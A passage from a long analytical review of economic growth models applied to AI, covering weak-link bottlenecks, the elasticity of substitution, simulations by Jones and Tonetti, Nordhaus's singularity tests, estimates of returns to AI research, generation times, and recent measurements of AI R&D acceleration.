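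The reply works only if the society can use its extra output to get more of every input, including labour. Since birth rates fell, greater wealth has not led to more workers. If machines account for 40 per cent of production, doubling them without adding workers multiplies output by 1.32. The gain in technology brings that to 1.66, which is too little to pay for another doubling of machines and research, so growth doesn't accelerate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that, for growth to accelerate, doubling all the inputs that a society can buy more of has to multiply output by at least 1.6 before the gain in technology. AI that could replace workers generally would put the economy well above that threshold, but AI that replaced only some might not.

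### When nine tasks out of ten become instant

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-rings brittle. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's O-ring model of economic development, published in 1993, the same year as his model of population and technology. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the idea with a car. Some parts might withstand 300 miles per hour, but the parts that can't will limit the car's speed. Jones calls such parts *weak links*.

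Suppose a job passes through ten teams, one after another, and each team needs an hour. If machines make nine of the ten steps instant, the job takes one hour instead of ten, and any further speedup has to come from the tenth step.

In an economy, the gain also depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti show that if tasks with a share s of total costs become infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

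(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, the formula matches the ten teams.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nine tenths of all tasks | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, free and unlimited cognitive work would make the economy only 19 per cent larger, because land, raw materials and manual work would still limit output.

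Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of model but let people and equipment move to the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5 and nine tenths of tasks automated, the gain is then a hundredfold instead of tenfold. In the example, the nine idle teams join the tenth and make its step ten times as fast, so the job takes six minutes. The same assumption would raise the gain from automating cognitive work from 19 to 78 per cent. The true figure probably lies in between, since an accountant can't start rewiring houses the next day but might retrain over several years.

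The choice of σ matters even more, since it can make the difference between a gain of 2.7 and one of 1,000. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti cite one of 0.4 to 0.5. However, these estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, not how easily one task makes up for another. Jones and Tonetti point out that the two differ once firms can respond to prices by automating more tasks, so the estimates are only indirect evidence for σ.

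History gives the weak-link view some support. American income per person kept growing at its usual steady rate through electrification, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet. A desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but it hasn't made its owner anywhere near that much more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that none of those inventions could replace human labour in general. Labour is the one major input that a rich society can't simply buy more of, so a machine that could replace it would differ from earlier inventions. This is a good reason to treat full automation as a special case, but it doesn't apply to the decades in which automation is only partial.

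### Two simulated futures

An earlier paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had shown that weak links could slow growth for a long time, and that growth could still explode if AI took over the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti tried to quantify this using American data.

Nobody had recorded which tasks machines had taken over and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in past decades. This method put the automated share of tasks in private business at 33 per cent in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the later growth in productivity would not have occurred.

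Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and the results depend on it. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines could be as small as 0.1 points.

They then ran the model forward under two scenarios. In the first, automation continues as it has in private business generally. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

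Both versions assume that ideas get harder to find, with φ at −2. They differ in the strength of the feedback from ideas to automation and back to ideas. Jones and Tonetti summarise this strength in one number: 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. Growth explodes if the number is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if it is below 1. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, the eventual rate in the slow version is 19 per cent a year, which the economy approaches extremely slowly. At 0.9, it would be only 9 per cent. A small error in the historical estimates could therefore completely change the forecast for the distant future.

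Jones and Tonetti varied the share of tasks that machines can never do. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth ends up at about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the slow version of the model, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth figures can't reveal a weak link until it begins to limit growth, just as early data can't reveal the ceiling of a logistic curve.

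The estimates are still changing. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put the slow version's gain by 2060 at 19 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites a later draft in which the fast version reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040. The fast version also starts at 4.2 per cent growth a year, about twice the actual rate.

Economists also disagree about how much AI will raise productivity growth over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the choices behind that figure and estimated 0.7.

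### Machines for the remaining tasks

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for at least several more decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth depends on, and growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. On this view, what AI systems learned in one task began to transfer to others about a decade ago, and that crossed a threshold that makes a century of data on single-purpose machines a poor guide to what comes next. The weak links after 2030 would be things like energy instead of human labour.

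Most of the disagreement, as Bayesian Investor recognises, is about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. The weak-link model doesn't predict when that will happen. If such robots do arrive around 2030, the model predicts rapid growth, because growth in the model explodes once machines can do the last tasks. However, the case for 2030 extrapolates a trend in cognitive tasks to physical ones, and robots have to be built, powered and repaired as well as trained.

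Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past automation but finds little in it that is specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies would concentrate on the tasks that were holding them back, because improving those would bring the largest profits. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment, and it doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas. AI might also change the exponents in the equation for ideas, by helping researchers choose better experiments (a higher λ) or combine earlier findings (a higher φ).

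Coey grants that such changes are much easier to propose than to model, and does not estimate how much faster growth would be. The point about directed research is the most persuasive, because a bottleneck raises the reward for removing it. But firms have had that incentive throughout the past century, and the historical estimates already reflect it.

Weak links may also fail to protect against the dangers of rapid change. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that damage to a single link can break a whole chain. Someone could use an AI system with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI has much effect on economic growth.

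### Faster computers and slow understanding

In 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not produce human-level software, because programmers would first need a scientific understanding of the mind. Such understanding doesn't improve at a predictable rate. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake".

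Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain looks, because the human genome contains that design and compresses to about 50 million bytes. The genome's size limits how much information the design can hold. But a short design can be very hard to understand, and the genome doesn't include anything a brain learns after birth.

Engineers have since avoided much of the problem by training neural networks on large amounts of data. They don't first have to explain how a brain does the same task, and they often don't understand how the finished network does it. Bayesian Investor thinks robot software, too, now mainly needs more data and computing power rather than new insights. The complexity brake still matters where trial and error is slow or expensive, as in medicine, but it no longer looks like a general barrier to capable machines.

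Another objection is that exponential growth in computing power may not bring exponential gains in what computers achieve. A 2018 blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, illustrated this with chess. Over more than 30 years, both computers and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but the Elo ratings of the best programs rose in roughly a straight line. If designing better machines is like playing better chess, each generation's extra intelligence will speed up the next design by less and less.

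The post expresses this as an equation in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Raising intelligence from a thousand times its starting level to a million times would then only double the rate of progress. Growth would be only slightly faster than linear, so Good's intelligence explosion would not happen.

Whether chess supports this depends on how skill is measured. A steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and neither scale is obviously right for the ability to design machines. The post concedes that nobody can know for certain whether machine design resembles chess, but it does refute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

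### How far away the physical limits are

Even the steady growth of the past two centuries, which sceptics take as normal, can't last forever. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for another 10,000 years, it would become 10⁸⁶ times as large as it is today. The Milky Way has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support more than ten million billion economies of today's size. Holden Karnofsky has used a calculation of this kind to argue that ordinary growth is a brief phase.

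But a limit that rules out 10,000 years of growth may still allow a lot of growth in the next 50. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as people use, though other figures in their review imply ten thousand times, and Chaisson's estimate of world energy use implies about 2,300 times. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if energy and land use had to rise in proportion to output, output could therefore grow by a factor of 60 to 70 before habitable land ran out.

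A hundredfold increase takes 233 years at 2 per cent annual growth, but less than 18 years at 30 per cent, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth in this literature. The economy could therefore grow explosively for more than a decade and still level off in an S-curve. It could also collapse, as in Roodman's model with natural resources.

The speed at which people can build factories, power stations and robots may limit growth sooner than any law of physics does. China sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year and briefly managed about 15. Erdil and Besiroglu think that AI could help to double the higher figure, to about 30 per cent. But China was catching up, so it could copy designs and buy machinery that other countries had already developed, while an economy at the technological frontier would have no more advanced economy to copy.

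### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

A growth explosion should show up in economic statistics before it becomes obvious. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for such early signs. He built a model in which ever cheaper information gradually replaces other inputs, then checked whether the economy was moving as the model predicts.

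Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical model run in which labour is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates and capital takes a rising share of income, even though the rate of innovation never changes.

The result depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. Suppose capital earns a third of all income and then becomes ten times as productive. With an elasticity of 1.25, its share rises to 44 per cent, because firms use much more of it. With an elasticity of 0.5, its share falls to about 5 per cent, because capital is now abundant and labour limits output. Nordhaus calls this substitutability the key question, and it is also the main point on which Jones and the forecasters of explosive growth disagree.

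Nordhaus drew six predictions from the model, and the best estimates for four of them had the opposite sign to the one predicted. Productivity growth, for example, should have been speeding up but was slowing down. Futurism instead reports that two of seven indicators pointed towards a singularity. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* takes to mean not before 2100.

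One indicator, capital's share of income, has since moved in the direction the model predicts. In American private business, it rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, according to the figures that Jones and Tonetti use. If it kept rising by the same amount each year, it would reach 100 per cent in about 150 years. The rise is only slight evidence for the model, because many things other than AI can raise capital's share, including higher rents and weaker competition.

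The tests can also miss an acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline simulation, growth accelerates while capital's share stays close to 37 per cent, so a steady share doesn't rule out an acceleration. The statistics also can't capture a technology that firms have not yet adopted. Nordhaus gave good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in 2015. Extending that finding to 2100 assumes that a change would build up gradually, and the main dispute is whether AI would work that way.

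### Nine objections and their combined weight

Erdil and Besiroglu review the case that AI able to do most or all human work would lead to explosive growth, along with nine objections to it. They call growth explosive if world output in some year is at least 30 per cent above its previous record. The table gives their main reply to each objection and how likely they think the objection is to prevent explosive growth.

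| Objection | Main reply | Likely to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Economic and military rivalry makes lasting agreement difficult | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Large reserves remain | Unlikely |
| Automation takes decades | The last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to use without supervision | Partial automation could still raise output many times over | Unlikely |
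| Statistics miss the growth | Past errors show little consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research gets too hard | Adding digital workers may be enough | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human services | The preference would have to cover a very large share of spending | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None replaced labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets a limit | The limit is far away | Very unlikely |

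The reply about slow automation is the most interesting because it uses the weak-link argument to support a forecast of rapid growth. If machines took over 1 per cent of tasks every year, output would grow slowly for decades and then extremely fast as the last bottlenecks disappeared. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation follows this pattern. But the rapid growth depends on machines taking over the last tasks. If people insist on human teachers or therapists, as they still pay to watch human chess players, some tasks may stay with people however capable machines become.

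The argument that adding digital workers would be enough is also less secure than it appears in the table. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the computing power to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, growth would exceed 30 per cent a year if society invested a fifth of its income, an ordinary share. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If the true figure were ten times higher, which they also consider possible, society would have to invest all its income to grow that fast. At the rate they assume, hardware prices would fall tenfold in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the effect of so much demand on chip prices.

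Even if each of the nine objections had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing an explosion, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be just 39 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. If large numbers of capable AI systems are good at solving problems in general, they will get around several bottlenecks at once, and if they are not, several will hold. They estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, provided that AI able to replace human workers arrives this century.

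Economists who answered a survey cited by Davidson were far more sceptical. Every one of them gave a probability of about 90 per cent that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. The survey gave them growth rates for the twentieth century only and did not mention AI, so their answers mostly show what economists expect when they are not prompted to think about it.

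In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises several of the same objections to the intelligence explosion itself. He argues that self-improving machines would have to sustain very rapid growth for a long time to leave human intelligence far behind. He finds this implausible because new ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks and physical limits constrain growth, and extra computing power brings only modest gains. In his view, those who predict an intelligence explosion have not produced strong enough evidence to outweigh these objections.

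Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects such growth to continue through many generations of machines. The weaker forecast that machines will go well past human ability is much easier to support, because a few rapid generations might be enough. Diminishing returns imply that growth will eventually slow, but they do not determine the level at which it slows.

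## Whether AI research can restart the acceleration

Growth stopped speeding up once extra output no longer brought extra people to think of new ideas. AI could restore that link, because a company can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI system on them. If the copies do research as well as people do, a richer society can again use its extra output to add researchers.

AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 contributors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. It estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a researcher's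 working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

### AI labour in the equation for ideas

The amount of AI labour depends on the computing power C that a company devotes to research and on the efficiency A with which its software uses that power. If either doubles, twice as many AI researchers can work at once:

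L = C·A

Putting this into Jones's equation for the production of ideas gives

dA/dt = k·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β)

Here k is a constant, λ again says how much progress extra researchers bring, and β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. (In the earlier notation, β is 1 − φ.) Dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = k·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, this is the growth equation that Roodman fitted to world output, with the growth exponent, B, equal to λ − β. Efficiency runs away if λ is larger than β. Economists usually state this condition as λ/β > 1 and call the ratio the returns to research effort.

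Suppose λ is 1. If β is 0.5, the ratio is 2, and each doubling of efficiency takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. If β is 2, the ratio is 0.5, and each doubling takes twice as long. In the second case, AI researchers still improve their own software, but the difficulty of the problems grows faster than the workforce.

The ratio λ/β can be estimated from the period when people did the research. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of the research workforce equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so the ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of the workforce. If efficiency doubles every year and the workforce every two years, the ratio is 2. The 25 doublings of chip density took about four doublings of research effort, which gives a ratio of about 6. For the economy as a whole, the exponents that Jones and Tonetti use give a ratio of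 only a third.

Investment in chips can sustain growth even when the ratio is below 1. With λ at 1 and β at 2, efficiency eventually grows at the same percentage rate as the stock of chips. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, efficiency would too, and the AI workforce would grow more than sixfold a year. Growth would no longer depend on birth rates, but it would be only exponential and would continue only as long as someone kept paying for more chips.

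Software is only one of several feedback loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, each of which can make research in the others more productive, and lets higher output fund more research. Growth accelerates if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so no single sector's loop has to do so alone. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of full automation, are more cautious about automating research alone. They find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could produce more machines, and that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it without automated production.

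### Estimates of the returns to AI research

The best available estimates are slightly above the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues take them from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of them include values below 1, at which progress would fade. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews earlier estimates and also treats runaway growth in software as plausible but unproven.

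Chan and colleagues average the central values to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so B is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast, and what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the doublings continued forever, training efficiency would become infinite two months later.

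A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord and most economists assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Setting λ at 1 and keeping the ratio the same lowers B to 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up then takes 23 months instead of 17. The date depends less on λ than on the ratio, which may be too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period that the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the ratio.

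Experiments also use chips. Suppose researchers have to test each idea at 1 per cent of the scale of the largest model, and the company has enough chips for 100 such tests. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can train a model at twice the effective scale, but each test also has to double in effective scale, so it uses as many chips as before. The company has more AI researchers but can still run only 100 tests. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to scale up in this way. It is possible if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Nobody outside the companies knows which is true.

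Some work also has to happen in order. If a project needs twenty experiments and each depends on the result of the last, even a million researchers can't finish it faster than the experiments can be run one after another. Epoch AI, a research group, says such limits on parallel work could make a singularity come later than the simplest models imply. Economists have tested those models only against growth of a few per cent a year, so applying them to a workforce that multiplies every few months is a long extrapolation.

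The equation also doesn't distinguish a larger workforce from a cleverer one. Ord describes the result as a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two and derives a two-part condition, based on how efficiently AI does the tasks it can already do and how many tasks it can do. If a model can't find the fault in a failed experiment, people would still have to find it, even with millions of copies of the model running. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. They also cite economists who found that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level at which AI progress would accelerate on its own, though newer systems are probably close.

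### The time one turn of the loop takes

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple version of the loop in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI systems took over designing faster computers, each doubling of computing speed would also double the designers' speed and halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next ones would take 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would become infinite.

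This would hardly change if the only obstacle were that new ideas get harder to find. If each doubling needed 12 per cent more research effort than the last, as it has for chip density, each would take 56 per cent as long as the one before, and the total time would rise only to about four and a half years. The argument's weak point is its assumption that everything speeds up together. New chips have to be made in a factory, and faster designers don't proportionally speed up the factory's construction or its machines.

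Ord builds a theory around this point. In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back at once, but real AI systems improve in steps, because a model can't help design its successor's successor until the successor exists. Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time* and proves that capability goes to infinity at a finite date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains add up without limit. The table gives a sequence for each case.

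| Generation times, in months | Efficiency after each generation | Total time for all generations | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, … | 2, 6, 24, 120, … | Infinite | No |
| 12, 6, 4, 3, … | 2, 6, 24, 120, … | Infinite | No |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | 2, 3, 4, 5, … | 24 months | Yes |

In the first row, efficiency doubles, then triples, then quadruples. This growth is faster than exponential, and efficiency rises 40-million-fold in five years. But it is still finite, because only ten generations have passed and each multiplied efficiency by a finite number. In the second row, the generation time is 12 months divided by the number of the generation. It shrinks towards zero, but too slowly for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. A thousand generations take seven and a half years, and a million take over fourteen. In the third row, each generation adds only as much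 efficiency as the one before, but the generation time halves, so infinitely many improvements fit into two years.

Ord concludes that such a loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity, although this looks like an unusual case in the standard equations. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero isn't enough for a singularity, because large leaps between generations can shorten the doubling time even if each generation takes just as long.

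The difference is large with Chan and colleagues' numbers. They report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a new model arrives exactly every three months, and the old one does all the research in the meantime. With the same λ, β and starting pace, efficiency rises about 18-fold in 18 months, compared with more than 500-fold when every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Growth still speeds up with each generation. Assuming that improvements arrive only with a new model every three months is too strict. Companies can improve a model after its initial training or make it cheaper to run without waiting for a successor, and more efficient training can shorten the wait, so the true path should lie somewhere between these two results.

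If generation times stop shrinking at some minimum and each generation improves efficiency by the same factor, growth settles at a new constant rate. Doubling every three months, for example, would mean 16-fold growth a year. Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as machines take over the work, exponential growth at machine speed, and a levelling off. On a graph of economic history, the middle of this sequence would look more like the start of another of Hanson's growth modes than like Roodman's hyperbola.

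### Measurements of AI progress

The most widely cited measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, developed it using mainly software tasks. The horizon's doubling time depends on both the period and the tasks, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) showed in January when it added long tasks and removed faulty ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

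| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 196 days |
| METR, original tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days |
| METR, revised tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, original tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days |
| METR, revised tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Latest trend | About 110 days |

Progress clearly sped up around 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported the change early, with doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. But the November figure is no shorter than METR's estimates for the period since 2024, so the table does not show doubling times that keep shrinking, as they would under hyperbolic growth. Fast exponential growth since 2024 fits the table at least as well. New tasks alone moved the estimated doubling time from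 109 days to 89, about the size of change a forecaster would be looking for.

Another of Ord's objections to using time horizons in this debate is that a time horizon, like an average time between failures, goes to infinity once a system is perfectly reliable at the tasks tested. Such a system might still learn slowly or lack originality, and its successors might still take months to train.

A more direct approach is to look for acceleration inside a company. METR staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks until the end of October 2026 and examined its internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the main finding as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. According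 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

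METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to affect the pace of progress, and not just the way researchers work. But it covers only one company and one year, and a single doubling of pace could be either a jump to a new steady rate or the start of runaway acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

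Anthropic has also used ratings by its own models to estimate how much of its research Claude leads. Chan and colleagues report that the share rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This growth is very rapid, but it must eventually slow because a share can't exceed 100 per cent. The share also doesn't measure the speed of research. If 26 per cent of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate implies a larger contribution from AI, which is possible only if AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, for example by writing their code.

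Choosing experiments well matters most if chips are the bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result weakens the claim that research judgement will long remain a task for people. But research would still need experiments, and less than a year of data can't distinguish acceleration from steady growth.

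Training efficiency has been improving quickly, but the rate of improvement is not known to be rising. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated gains of about sixfold a year, and Chan and colleagues derived their doubling time of 4.5 months from that estimate. Because the estimate is an average over several years, it can't show whether the rate changed during that period.

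Chips are the one input whose growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. That is still extremely fast by ordinary economic standards, but at this rate new supply takes about eleven months to grow by the factor of 2.3 that separated Opus 5.5 from the best experts in *TasteVal*.

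| Measure | Latest estimate | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times its earlier pace | Acceleration |
| Time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | Faster than before 2024, no clear acceleration since |
| Research led by Claude | 26 per cent | Rapid rise towards a ceiling |
| Efficiency in choosing experiments | Doubles every three months | Fast growth, short record |
| Efficiency in training | Sixfold a year | Fast growth, one average rate |
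| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5-fold a year | Slower than in 2023 |

A software explosion would have to happen while chip supply grows at roughly the rate in the last row. Faster software and better-chosen experiments can make up for scarce chips for a time, and how long depends on the returns to research. Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a mathematical singularity, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached.

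### Historical trends and direct evidence

Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give past trends when new measurements depart from them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes such a case. In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24 to allow for a recent speed-up. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks are only loosely comparable, but the forecast was closer than Cotra feared in March. METR's estimate was a single measurement with a wide interval, so it was weak evidence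 that the trend had broken.

Other forecasters hardly use long trends. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Jack Clark of Anthropic, predicts that within a year or two an AI system will train its own successor from start to finish, at least for models behind the frontier. Clark bases this on published research and the products AI companies sell. Like Good's argument, his forecast doesn't depend on the history of growth, but he runs a greater risk of assuming that AI will do throughout a company what it can do in a demonstration.

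Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics.

Whether AI will improve at AI research as it has at mathematics depends on how quickly it can check its results. A computer can check a formal proof almost at once, so a model can learn from enormous numbers of attempts. Chan and colleagues think much of AI research allows similar learning, because an AI agent can change code, run a test and see the result. But the most important results may require training a large model, which takes months and uses scarce chips. The progress in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that AI can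 acquire the abilities of a top researcher, but weaker evidence about how short a generation can become.

In a debate two weeks after Patel's essay, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil is not sceptical about explosive growth, as the review with Besiroglu shows, so Erdil and Patel disagree mainly about timing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an older survey in which AI researchers gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth would be explosive two years after machines reached a high general level of ability.

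Forecasters can agree on the recent measurements and still disagree about what will happen, because they read the history of growth differently. The count of past growth modes implies a chance of less than 4 per cent of another jump in the next ten years. Suppose one forecaster starts from 4 per cent and another, impressed by the long acceleration, starts from 50 per cent. Both think the recent measurements are ten times as likely if an AI-driven jump is coming as they are if it is not. The first should then give the jump a probability of 29 per cent and the second 91 per cent.

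Fisher and Severini reached a similar conclusion by studying the arguments themselves. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". They say the two camps disagree less about technical facts than about whether intelligence needs a biological basis, how far ahead anyone can predict, and how technology develops over the long run. They therefore object to leaving such forecasts to technical experts alone, because understanding how a model works doesn't settle questions about how history unfolds.

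They were writing in January 2025, before most of the measurements above existed. Some of the dispute has since become technical. It involves the factual questions of whether the returns to research exceed 1, whether small experiments are good enough, and how short a generation can get. A forecaster with good answers would have less need for a view about long-run history. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and Ord suggests they report their generation times. For now, outsiders see little of this information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, so people outside the company have to rely more on historical analogies than people inside it do.
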